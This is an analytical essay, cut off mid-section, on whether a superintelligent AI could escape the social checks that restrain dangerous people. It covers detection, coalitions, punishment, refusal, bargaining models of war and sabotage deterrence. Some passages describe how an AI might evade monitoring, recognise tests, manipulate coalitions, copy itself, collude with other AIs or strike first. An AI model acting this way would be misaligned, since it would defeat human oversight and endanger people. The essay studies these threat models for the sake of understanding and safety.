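# Could a Far More Intelligent Agent Outcompete and Endanger Humanity?

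## The claim, its terms and who disputes it

One of the main arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) endangers human survival is that an agent far more intelligent than people could outcompete them. Proponents start from how societies restrain dangerous individuals, such as a would-be tyrant. The people around him are about as capable as he is and vastly outnumber him, so they can find him out, resist him, imprison him or refuse to deal with him. A far more intelligent agent might escape these checks, and laws, institutions and morals, which change more slowly than technology, might not catch up in time. Critics reply that power comes more from cooperation, resources, trust and accumulated knowledge than from intelligence. Others object to discussing the subject at all because they think it diverts attention from the harm that AI does now.

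Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. People build a superintelligence, meaning an AI system, or a group of them, far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work.
2. Some of its aims conflict with human aims.
3. The social checks that restrain dangerous people (detection, coalitions, law, punishment, refusal to cooperate) fail against it.
4. Institutions do not adapt in time to make up for that failure.
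5. So the superintelligence can outcompete or endanger humanity.

Premise 2 has its own large literature on how AI systems acquire their goals. The sections below accept it for the sake of argument and test premises 3 and 4. If existing checks hold against a superintelligence, the argument fails regardless of the machine's goals. If they do not hold, governments and companies might still build new ones in time. The outcome would then depend on institutional lag, the delay between a technology's arrival and society's adjustment to it.

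Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express that race as a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences at time t. C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments, institutions and technical systems to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt AI systems. The gap widens when C_AI grows faster than C_control. They point out that little follows from a widening gap alone, because neither quantity has an agreed measure, safeguards may have margin to spare, and a constant gap may already be unsafe.

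### From Turing and Good to Ngo

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. The computing pioneer Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture in Manchester that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes the lecture in *If We Succeed* (2022).

The mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at such work could design a better one, which could do the same again. In a 1965 passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, he called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to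 Muehlhauser (2012), Good had written in 1959 that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. These passages describe no resistance from society, and the outcome depends entirely on the machine's docility. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) recommended a single machine under United Nations control and guessed that the explosion would come in 1978.

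In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends on humans. He also introduced the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world against all opposition. Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), framed the difficulty as one of control: how to keep absolute power over machines more powerful than their makers. He likened the arrival of superintelligent AI to a notice from a superior alien civilisation that it will land in thirty to fifty years. In a later essay, he argues that intelligence gives humans power over the world and other species, so whoever builds a superhuman intelligence must find a way to keep power over something stronger. This argument moves from "more intelligent" to "more powerful" without stating premise 3.

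Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, argued for the step more gradually. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI able to handle the full range of tasks that people can.) He called the reasoning the "second species" argument, because it ends with humanity as only the second most powerful species on Earth, and split it into four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than humans; these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; their goals will conflict with human ones; and they will gain control of humanity's future. Ngo thought the last claim depended on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them in use, and how well humans cooperate politically and economically. Those conditions cover most of premises 3 and 4. In his conclusion, Ngo was most confident in the first claim, then the fourth, and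 less confident in the two about goals, treating each claim as conditional on those before it. Joe Carlsmith, another writer on AI risk, gives a two-sentence version (AGIs would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans; that is scary) and concedes that it is far from airtight.

Good's date was wrong by decades, but premise 1 looks less remote now than it did to any of these writers. As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the companies that build them, and more than a billion people use AI. They have also settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Retraction Watch reported in "OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts..." (October 2026) that one unreleased model had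 solved or advanced 372 problems. But their abilities are uneven. Artificial Analysis found in "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." (November 2026) that a leading model guessed at 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. Whether excellence at proofs and code amounts to the "intelligence" in the argument depends on what the word means.

### Intelligence and power

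People in this debate use "intelligence" in two senses, often without noticing. One is success at reaching goals. Russell reports that this sense prevailed in AI research, where people judge a machine's intelligence by how likely its actions are to bring about its goals. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. Under these definitions, "intelligence brings power" needs no evidence, because an agent that reliably reaches its goals in a world full of other agents is already reaching them against opposition, and so already has power. The same definitions would also rate a dull heir who always gets his way as more intelligent than a brilliant physicist who loses every departmental vote.

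A defender can repair the definition by judging an agent only against the options open to it. A prisoner who makes the best possible use of a locked cell then counts as perfectly intelligent, despite being unable to escape. But under this definition, intelligence no longer guarantees success, because how much an agent gains by choosing better depends on its options, which is an empirical question.

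The other sense of intelligence is skill at abstract problems such as proving, predicting, programming and seeing how things work. Ngo means something close to this when he speaks of generalisable cognitive skills for understanding the world. Being intelligent in this sense does not automatically give an agent power. The word can mislead even as a measure of skill because, as Russell warns, AI abilities vary too much between kinds of task to fit on one scale. He gives the example of a search engine, which remembers very well but cannot plan, and a chess program, for which the reverse is true.

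From here on, intelligence means the ability to understand, predict and find effective ways to achieve a goal. Power means the ability to get what one wants when others resist, whether through force, money, authority or persuasion. Defining them separately lets us ask how much intelligence it takes to gain power.

Power comes in different kinds that do not convert freely into one another. John Wentworth's *Three Notions of "Power"* illustrates this with three men. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, had great dominance but little bargaining power. Foreign envoys submitted to him, but he sent them home with gifts often worth more than those they had brought. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, had the bargaining power to sell the company to Facebook for $1 billion in 2012 but little dominance, since he commanded only 13 employees. Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer, deliberately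 gave his wife and children cowpox in 1774 to protect them from smallpox, twenty years before Edward Jenner made the method popular. Louis XV of France died of smallpox that same year, despite his wealth and authority.

Jesty's case is one of intelligence on the definitions above, because his obstacle was a disease rather than a person. It shows that knowledge can achieve what rank and money cannot, but not that it defeats people who are trying to stop you. Wentworth expects highly capable AIs to rely on trade and know-how far more than on dominance. A commenter objected that dominance will stay crucial because it underlies defence, law and taxation. The objection matters a good deal for premise 3, since law and punishment are the checks that a superintelligence would have to get past.

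### Sudden or slow, one or many

The conclusion that a superintelligence could "outcompete or endanger" humanity covers two different scenarios. In a takeover, an agent or group seizes control over humanity's future against the will of most people. In gradual disempowerment, nobody seizes control, but people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, government and culture. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish the possible end states: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence, in which people might still survive and even prosper. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for another. Someone arguing for extinction has to explain why scattered populations could neither intervene nor adapt, while the case for permanent disempowerment requires an explanation of why people who have handed over decisions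 could never take them back.

The takeover story involves a decisive strategic advantage, which is a high bar. Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, records a discussion from an online reading group that Katja Grace ran on Bostrom's book. Participants discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this too strict, since it might be enough to steal, or to control a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armed forces. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even a 10,000-fold rise would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. He is right on these figures, since the team would have $10 trillion a year, about an eighth of Russell's $76 trillion figure for the world economy. Christiano added that a 1,000-fold rise would leave the team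 smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to get away with stealing theirs. He saw little reason to think AI exceptional unless there was a fast and unexpected jump in capability, or in the value of AI research itself, which could take a company from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%.

Productivity is not the only route to an AI takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting some years later, pointed out that a takeover might look like a war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them, rather than a war between robots and humans. An AI could also cause a catastrophe without dominating anyone, by wrecking civilisation and perishing with it.

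The word "agent" is also ambiguous. The opening comparison sets one clever individual against a multitude that restrains it largely by its numbers, but software can be copied. Good suggested early on that machines could communicate so much faster than a human committee that they might act as one, and it would become "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He supposed that an American and a Russian machine would decide to join together. Ngo also expects copying, and learning among many AGIs, to matter in the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. If many copies shared one purpose, humanity would lose its advantage in numbers as well as in intelligence. That would make premise 3 much easier to believe, but whether the copies would share a purpose is a separate question.

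Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports Microsoft economist Glen Weyl's view that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems. On this view, an AI should be measured against a whole society, with its markets, sciences and states, and an AI that outclasses any single person does not necessarily outclass a society.

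### Today's positions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research non-profit, takes the argument furthest. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that superintelligence will very probably pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome of building it with anything like present methods is human extinction. The first of these claims rests on hardware and precedent. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can add processors to a machine far more easily than evolution could widen the human birth canal to fit a bigger brain. In the board game Go, AI went in about a year from never beating the worst human professionals to never losing to the best, and one program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of learning from scratch.

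These are good reasons to accept premise 1 but much weaker reasons to accept premise 3, because a Go player cannot call in allies, refuse to play or cut off the opponent's electricity. MIRI holds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert the catastrophe, so it does not treat premise 4 as settled either.

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, rejects the terms of the discussion. His *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025) describes talk of superintelligence as a strategy for power. Executives who warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology, he argues, make themselves indispensable, attract investment and escape ordinary accountability, while attention drifts away from warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance, traumatised content moderators and biased policing software. He traces the idea from Cold War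 strategists through internet rationalists to well-funded effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to maximise long-term good by calculation. He observes that people have predicted human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century, and that the date has kept slipping, as Good's did.

Much of this concerns who gains from the claim, but a claim can enrich its promoters and still be true. Two of his points do bear on the premises. He prefers to understand intelligence as bound to bodies, relationships and particular settings, which would make a general lead over humanity harder even to define. He also retells the events of November 2023, when the board of the AI company OpenAI tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire them and Altman. Altman returned and the board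 members resigned. This fits the critics' account of where power comes from, because money and loyalty prevailed over formal authority. But it also does not reassure us about premise 4, because a check on an AI developer failed when someone tried to use it.

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to find where the two camps diverge by analysing the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview series popular among technologists. They used three language models to break the remarks of 408 speakers, from 463 transcripts, into chains of reasoning. Two models worked separately and a third reconciled their results. The models also sorted each premise by type and filled in premises that the speaker had left unstated. This yielded 1,719 chains about AI and, after filtering, 1,130 conclusions on its risks and effects. Of the 82 conclusions that dealt with existential risk, 43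 were pessimistic, 26 optimistic and 13 neutral.

The researchers then paired every optimistic chain with every pessimistic one, 1,118 pairs in all, and found a real disagreement in 1,072. For each disagreement, they looked for the root, the earliest conflict that did not depend on another. The table compares how often each type of root occurred with how often it would be expected if that depended only on how common each type of premise was.

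| Type of premise at the root | Share of disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 36.85% | 27.95% |
| Forecast | 26.68% | 15.11% |
| Factual | 18.84% | 38.13% |
| Definitional | 17.26% | 3.68% |
| Moral | 1.23% | 15.13% |

The first disagreement between optimists and pessimists was usually about mechanisms and hardly ever about values. Above all, they disagreed about whether AI is an artefact that people can design and control or a process that produces properties nobody planned. In one pairing of computer scientists, Yann LeCun holds that design can control AI behaviour and that society will improve its guardrails as systems advance, while Roman Yampolskiy holds that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. Definitions were the root of the disagreement nearly five times as often as expected, which partly justifies the attention given to defining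 "intelligence" and "power".

The percentages are less reliable than their decimals suggest. One guest's chain can enter up to 43 pairs, so a few talkative guests have a large effect on the results. Speakers left more than 90% of moral premises unstated, so the language models had to supply most of them, and disagreements over moral premises may be the easiest to miss. The guests were also unrepresentative, since about 88% were men, and academics and technology executives made up over 60% of those who discussed AI risk. Truong and colleagues do not try to judge who is right. They suggest that research can narrow the range of reasonable answers about human control and safeguards, one of the largest areas of dispute, but cannot settle the matter.

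### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody has observed a superintelligence dealing with a society that opposed it, so all the evidence on premises 3 and 4 is indirect. Philosophers can identify what social checks depend on, such as rough equality, which means that a coalition can overcome any individual, but philosophy can't establish how large a lead would end that equality. Mathematical models can be used to estimate the lead, but only with assumptions about how intelligence turns into advantage, and most of the dispute between the two sides is about those assumptions.

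Humanity's dominance over other animals is the only known case of a very large gap in intelligence. One case is limited evidence, and humans also had language and cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that generations pass on and improve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has appealed to human careers in criticising the claim. Researchers have measured the ability and success of thousands of people, but all of them fall within the narrow range of human talent. Conquests and coups show that a small group can sometimes defeat a large society, but the effect of cleverness is hard to separate from that of weapons, disease and local allies, and failed attempts are recorded less often.

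Tests on AI itself provide more direct evidence. Experiments can isolate persuasion, strategy or coordination and compare each with human performance, but they usually involve short tasks in which the people facing the AI have little at stake. In markets and computer security, real money is at stake and opponents fight back. However, people still choose the targets and own the proceeds, so gains may reflect their resources as much as the machine's intelligence. The main evidence on premise 4 is how long laws, organisations and morals took to adjust to earlier technologies. That record can establish the usual delay, but it is a weaker guide to AI, which might shorten the time available and also help legislators to use it.

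## Why societies can restrain dangerous people, and whether they could restrain a far smarter agent

According to premise 3, social checks would fail against a superintelligence. Whether they would depends on why they work against people. Political philosophers argued centuries ago that these checks work because people are close enough to equal that nobody can safely ignore everyone else.

### Equality in Hobbes, Hume and Hart

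The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people differ too little for anyone to claim a benefit that others could not claim as well. He wrote that even the physically weakest person "has strength enough to kill the strongest", whether by stealth or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought minds were more equal still, because prudence is only experience, and people gain equal experience when they apply themselves to the same things for the same time. Half in jest, he called people's contentment with their own share of wisdom the best sign that it is equally distributed.

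Hobbes argued that equality leads to conflict. People with equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies, and each has reason to strike first. He thought only a common power that everyone fears could end this. But equality also means that nobody can expect to win such a war alone, so everyone has a reason to accept that power.

Hobbes's case for mental equality is weak when applied to AI. He set aside science, or reasoning from general rules, because very few people have it and only in a few things. He also thought prudence came from experience, and assumed that everyone gets the same amount of time to acquire it. A machine that runs thousands of copies and pools what they learn could gain more experience in a week than a person does in a lifetime, so by his reasoning it would be more prudent. Risse (2020), in *Dangerous Science*,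 describes another reading, in which Hobbes thought people were unequal but obliged to acknowledge each other as equals for the sake of peace. That arrangement could survive a large gap in ability, but only while the more capable party also needed peace.

A century later the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined a species of rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist or retaliate. He thought compassion would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice, and they could hold property only with our permission. Society, he wrote, "supposes a degree of equality", and without it the weak can rely only on the compassion of the strong. In the argument about AI, humans are in the position of Hume's creatures.

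Hume was explaining the purpose of justice, not predicting how the strong behave, but he gave real cases. One was the human treatment of animals. Another was the European treatment of American Indians, in which Europeans' belief in their own superiority tempted them to abandon justice and even humanity. In the third, he wrote that men acting together had the force to keep women in subjection everywhere, but that women could commonly "break the confederacy" through their influence over individual men. A weaker group, or a clever individual facing a coalition, can therefore protect itself if it can divide the stronger side.

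The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), used five plain facts to explain why every workable society has rules against violence, theft and broken promises. Four are that people are vulnerable to attack, have limited altruism, live with scarce resources, and have limited understanding and strength of will. The fifth is "approximate equality". Hart granted that people differ in intellect even more than in strength or agility, but argued that no individual can dominate the rest for long "without co-operation", since even the strongest must sleep. Tyrants have always had helpers, and a coup needs soldiers who will obey.

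Hart argued that equality also makes punishment possible, because those who keep the rules willingly are normally stronger together than any likely combination of those who break them. If some people were vastly more powerful than others, punishing them could fail and would be at least as dangerous as leaving them alone. The weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get, and rival strong men would fight or keep an uneasy peace. Hart thought international relations already illustrated this. States had been so unequal that no one could organise sanctions against the powerful ones, and international law had dealt only with matters that no state considered vital.

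Hart's wording suggests three questions for judging whether an agent's lead would end rough equality: must the agent rest, does it need helpers, and how long could it hold out against everyone else? Software does not sleep, and if it can copy itself, it can supply some of its own helpers. But it needs electricity and machines to run on, which people control for now.

### How foragers restrain would-be rulers

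Anthropologists have studied societies that have no police or courts and must rely on coalitions. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993) discusses small societies whose members are roughly political equals. Christopher Boehm argued that these societies have ambitious men, as all societies do, but their followers combine to dominate them. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* (Ronay, 2025) lists the methods: criticism, ridicule, disobedience, desertion, removal and, at the extreme, assassination. The Yaruro of South America killed a chief who made his own deals with outsiders. Boehm observed that a whole community can readily kill a leader who has no bodyguards or loyal police.

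To find out how common such killings are, Boehm (2014), in *The moral consequences of social selection*, surveyed reports on 50 societies of mobile hunter-gatherers, chosen to resemble those of the late Pleistocene, before farming. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Noble Savages*, he had reviewed all 339 hunter-gatherer cultures that ethnographers have described, judged 150 representative of our ancestors, and so far studied 50 of those. In 24 of the 50, ethnographers reported that the group had put someone to death. The largest category of offence was intimidating the group, with 21 of 45 reports:

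| Form of intimidation | Societies reporting an execution for it |
|---|---|
| Malicious sorcery | 11 |
| Repeated murder | 5 |
| Acting as a tyrant in some other way | 3 |
| Psychotic aggression | 2 |

These figures support a narrower conclusion than "foragers kill tyrants". Only three of the 21 reports concern someone who acted as a tyrant in a way other than murder or sorcery. More than half concern sorcery, so groups also killed people over powers they could not have had. One society can appear in several rows, so the 21 reports should not be treated as 21 societies. Works in Progress' *The prehistoric psychopath* seems to make this mistake when it puts the share of groups that executed bullies at 42%. Boehm pointed out that his ethnographies are incomplete and cover only about a century. His prediction that every such society would turn out to have killed a bully over ten thousand years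 is an extrapolation.

*Norm violations and punishments across human societies* (Garfield, Ringen and colleagues, 2023) found that, in 131 largely non-industrial societies, damage to reputation was the punishment associated with egalitarianism, while execution was moderately associated with social stratification. The study covered punishments for adultery, rape, cowardice in war and offences involving food or religion, but not bullying, so it does not refute Boehm. It does suggest that egalitarian societies rely more on gossip and ridicule than on killing to restrain people day to day.

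Any coalition relies on people's willingness to punish on someone else's behalf, and this willingness seems to be nearly universal. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, found it in about 94% of 60 societies. They also note that punishing takes time and resources and invites retaliation.

A community may lose several people before it stops a dangerous member, as one well-documented case shows. John Halstead and Phil Thomson, writing in Works in Progress, recount a study of the !Kung of the Kalahari, which recorded 22 killings over 35 years in a population of roughly 400. Thirteen were connected with two men, Gau and Twi, and the community eventually killed both. After a neighbour hit Twi with a poisoned arrow, Twi stabbed a woman in the face and shot her husband before the others took cover and killed him.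 Twi had no great advantage over his neighbours, yet they took years to stop him.

Hierarchy can protect such men. Halstead and Thomson describe Moawa, a chief among the Yanomami, who live partly by farming. He personally murdered at least 22 people, and his own village despised and feared him. Ronay reports that people also tolerate and even support a domineering leader when their group is competing with others. Similarly, a government competing with another might be slow to restrain an AI that was helping it win.

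Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2018) argue in *Zoon Politikon* that power among chimpanzees rests on the alpha male's physical prowess, while among human ancestors it rested on the ability to persuade and lead creatively. If they are right, armed coalitions made persuasion a better route to power than brute strength. The forager evidence is therefore less reassuring about a very clever agent than about a very strong one.

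### Detection, coalition, punishment and refusal

The social checks depend on different conditions, so an AI might escape one while remaining subject to another. Being able to copy itself and act quickly could give it as much of an advantage as its intelligence.

**Detection** requires visible signs, people who can interpret them and time to act. An intelligent agent can predict where its watchers will look. Hobbes thought the weak could use secrecy against the strong, but a more intelligent agent would be better at secrecy than they are. The philosopher Simon Goldstein adds in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that an AI's plans emerge from training instead of being written by engineers, so its makers have little insight into how it will pursue its goals, and it may behave differently in new surroundings than it did in tests. It may also make decisions far too fast for a person to review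 each one.

However, watchers do not have to be as clever as the agent to catch it. An accountant can catch a brilliant embezzler because the money is missing, and large-scale computing leaves traces in electricity use, network traffic and payments. Copying can even help the watchers, since developers can run the same system thousands of times in staged situations, which no detective can do with a suspect. This helps less if the system can tell when it is being tested. A short, purely digital operation seems hardest to detect, and one that requires building factories seems easiest.

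A coalition needs members who agree that there is a threat, trust each other to act, and are stronger together than their opponent. An agent that understands people well could undermine that agreement by flattering some members, bribing others and persuading the rest that the danger lies elsewhere. It could also match the coalition's strength by copying itself. A human tyrant has to win over helpers and keep them loyal, which gives them the chance to refuse, whereas an AI might only need more computers. The number of copies it could run would depend on the hardware it controlled, and experiments can begin to test whether those copies would act together.

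AIs with different aims might also learn to cooperate. In Goldstein's sketch, they first go on strike at companies that use AI workers, then pool funds, vote by online poll and set up schemes for mutual protection, and eventually have their own police and taxes. He does not think they would need a government to fight a war, since most wars today are civil wars. They would also form coalitions faster than humans, who usually rely on slow meetings and negotiations.

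**Punishment** deters only an offender who has something to lose and expects to be caught. An AI that wants to accomplish anything in the world would have something to lose, since it would be worse off without its hardware and money. Inverted Passion's blog post *You can't jail an AI* argues that AIs will know that nobody can jail or kill them, because they are made of information and can be copied. But the copies run on chips that someone can switch off or confiscate. Copying does weaken punishment, since many copies with a single goal could sacrifice one and lose little.

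Intelligence weakens deterrence by making capture less likely. If the penalty for a crime is nine times as bad as the gain is good, the crime is worth committing on average whenever the chance of capture is below one in ten. Deterring an agent that cuts the chance to one in a hundred would require a penalty 99 times the gain, but penalties are limited, because the worst anyone can do to an AI is destroy it and undo its work. Punishment also does not deter an offence that removes the people who would punish it. Human law has the same gap, since nobody prosecutes the leaders of a successful coup while they hold power.

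**Refusal to cooperate** works when an agent needs something that other people supply. However intelligent it is, an agent still needs electricity and chips, and it still has to wait for a ship to cross the ocean. These are chokepoints, which it cannot pass without someone's permission or a fixed delay. Intelligence alone does less to defeat this check than the other three.

Refusing to cooperate with an AI works only if nearly everybody takes part. An AI that needs a supplier has to find only one who is greedy, deceived or unaware of whom he is dealing with. It can also copy itself to replace people who do mental work, so a strike by programmers would achieve little. People may also come to depend on AI. If it runs hospitals, power grids and payrolls, people who refuse to deal with it may hurt themselves more than they hurt the AI. This could happen through gradual disempowerment, without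 any AI having tried to escape control.

### Whether law and trade would make peace pay

An agent that could defeat these checks might still do better by leaving people alone. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that differing aims do not by themselves cause conflict, because humans also have differing aims, yet mostly trade and obey the law. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib make a related case for giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts.

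The usual example is an AI that wants only more paperclips. If the law forbids it to own anything, it has little to lose by stealing, but if it can own a factory, it can make paperclips openly and would put the factory at risk by stealing. It then has a reason not to steal even if it doesn't care about people. On this view, property and contract law spread because they made cooperation work, and people came to respect them later, so AIs facing similar problems could adopt similar habits.

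But the example assumes an AI of roughly human ability, for which crime is not worth the risk. A far more capable one might make even more paperclips by owning the factory and also committing undetected crimes. Property rights give it a reason to preserve the system as a whole but no reason to obey any particular rule that it can break in secret. Law among humans also relies on moral inhibition as well as self-interest. Most people would not consider murdering a business rival even if they could get away with it, which makes it much easier to staff the police and courts with people who do their jobs honestly. Nobody knows whether AIs would have that inhibition.

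AIs could also keep the law among themselves and leave humans out. Hart observed that a viable society must protect some of its members but need not protect all, and masters in slave-owning societies often dealt scrupulously with one another. Defenders of the trade argument answer that humans, unlike animals, can negotiate and keep agreements. They add that AIs might protect the less capable because they expect newer AIs to outclass them in turn, and that people who had lost their influence would no longer be worth attacking. The last point is only partly convincing, because a powerless people can still occupy land that someone else wants, as the American Indians did. The case for law and trade is stronger for AIs near the human level than for a superintelligence, though offering the early AIs good terms might affect what comes later.

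### A bargaining model of war

Goldstein examines the same question with a model that political scientists use to explain why wars happen although they are wasteful. Two sides dispute a prize worth 1. They can divide it or fight. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize and both sides suffer losses. Suppose an AI would win with probability *p* and war would cause each side losses worth *c*. Fighting is then worth *p* − *c* to the AI and (1 − *p*) − *c* to humanity. The AI will accept any share of at least *p* − *c*, and humanity will concede any share up to *p* + *c*. Since *p* − *c* is smaller than *p* + *c*, some peaceful division is better for both than war.

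If the AI has a 0.7 chance of winning and war lowers each side's expected payoff by 0.1, fighting is worth 0.6 to the AI and 0.2 to humanity. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than war would. Goldstein's version uses the same reasoning, but war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. If *p* is the AI's chance of winning, the range then runs from *p*(1 − *d*) to 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The upper limit given here corrects a slip in the one he prints. With *p* still at 0.7 and *d* at 0.2, the range is 0.56 to 0.76.

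The model predicts peace only if the two sides roughly agree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chances at 0.9 and humanity puts them at 0.5. The AI will demand a share of at least 0.8, and humanity will concede at most 0.6, so no deal is possible. Goldstein expects such disagreements because tests of AI ability do not translate into odds of victory, there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and either side might bluff. Some people may refuse to believe that an AI could win at all.

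Even with perfect information, a deal can fail if power is shifting. Suppose both sides know that the AI's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.7 to 0.95:

| | Now | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of winning | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Value of fighting to the AI | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Value of fighting to humanity | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| AI shares that both sides prefer to war | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.85 to 1.00 |

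The AI might offer to take 0.7 now and promise never to ask for more. But once its chance of winning reaches 0.95, it could get 0.85 by fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.7. Humanity would then get 0.15 at most, and perhaps nothing, whereas fighting immediately is worth 0.2. If only the later division counts, humanity does better to attack now, even though it will probably lose. An AI that foresees the attack has reason to strike first. Hobbes described the same fear between equals, but here it arises because the two sides will soon no longer be equal.

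The AI could try to compensate humanity in advance. If it gave humanity the whole prize until the shift in power and 0.15 of it afterwards, humanity would prefer the deal to war as long as the period before the shift accounted for more than about 6% of the prize's total value. A sudden shift leaves too little time for this, which fits Goldstein's view that fast, discontinuous jumps in power are especially dangerous. He expects AI to produce such jumps because new abilities can appear abruptly as systems grow and because AIs may help to improve AI.

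Humans rely on courts that are stronger than either party to enforce contracts. No court would be stronger than a superintelligence. Goldstein proposes capping improvements in AI capabilities, which would keep *p* from rising, but an AI's right to improve itself is one of the things the two sides would be bargaining over. An off-switch raises the same difficulty, because agreeing to one would weaken the AI.

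He also worries about how such a war would escalate. Human enemies sometimes limit wars by tacitly respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or a ban on one type of weapon. An AI may have no territory, cities or civilians of its own, which leaves fewer limits for both sides to recognise.

Goldstein restricts the model to AIs with roughly human-level power because a far more powerful agent would have little reason to bargain, just as people do not bargain with an anthill before stepping on it. In the model's formula, the smallest share the AI will accept approaches the whole prize as its chance of winning approaches 1 and its losses from fighting approach zero. A peaceful division is still possible in theory, but it would leave humanity with almost nothing. Trade could help humanity only if people could produce something that the AI would lose by fighting them.

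### Other AIs and rival states as members of the coalition

People might not have to restrain a superintelligence by themselves. If several AIs had different aims and similar abilities, each would have reason to stop the others from taking over, and there would again be rough equality, at a higher level of ability. AIs could also monitor one another faster than humans could, which would help detect dangerous behavior.

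Such a coalition would protect humans only if its members had a reason to include them. AIs that could overpower humanity together might agree to divide its property instead of fighting over it. The weak do somewhat better in Hart's picture of a world with several strong men, where they get protection, but on the strong men's terms. The plan also needs the AIs to be independent of each other. Systems trained by the same company in similar ways might share faults or find it easy to collude, and adding more copies of one model doesn't necessarily add any independence.

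Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that no major power would let another seek dominance through AI, because a rival's superintelligence could threaten everyone else's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it. Other states would therefore sabotage the project by covertly degrading the training of its models, by cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. The three authors call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the leading AI powers are already in it. To keep it stable, they recommend clear warnings about what would provoke each response, data centres built far from cities, and enough openness for rivals to see what happens inside them.

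The proposal has the advantage of acting before the superintelligence exists, while rough equality still holds. Data centres are also large, fixed and use a lot of electricity, so they are easier to find and disable than a finished program. In terms of Goldstein's model, sabotage is a limited form of preventive war, and the threat of it is meant to stop the power shift from starting.

However, this deterrent works only if a state can distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial progress while the signs are still ambiguous, and then act before the decisive advance. If that advance came from a better algorithm rather than a bigger data centre, outsiders might see nothing to attack, and bombing the data centre would not destroy knowledge of the algorithm. The threat also deters governments rather than AIs. If a system had already escaped and copied itself elsewhere, striking the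 original site would achieve little, and states that mistrusted each other would have to cooperate to hunt it down.

A threat of sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent, since the target might retaliate or attack first. Governments have often hesitated for this reason, though Israel did bomb an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, as Goldstein recounts. Hendrycks and colleagues' own examples include the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and American deliberations in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States carried out neither attack, and the Soviet Union and China both built nuclear arsenals.

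## Mathematical models of how much advantage intelligence gives

Goldstein's bargaining model takes the AI's chance of winning a war as given. Estimating that chance requires knowing how much a lead in intelligence improves an agent's results. Mathematical models of this have mostly dealt with research, since an AI that meant to overpower humanity with a new weapon would first have to invent it.

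### Intelligence as choosing the right experiment

Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers an unusually explicit model. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, wanted to test the idea of a "fast takeoff", in which an AI goes from human level to dominance within days or weeks. He separates three things that arguments for it often run together:

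- Intelligence is skill at choosing which hypotheses to test. If two systems have the same information and the same computing budget, the more intelligent one is the one whose proposals pass experimental tests more often.
- Knowledge is the stock of hypotheses that have already passed.
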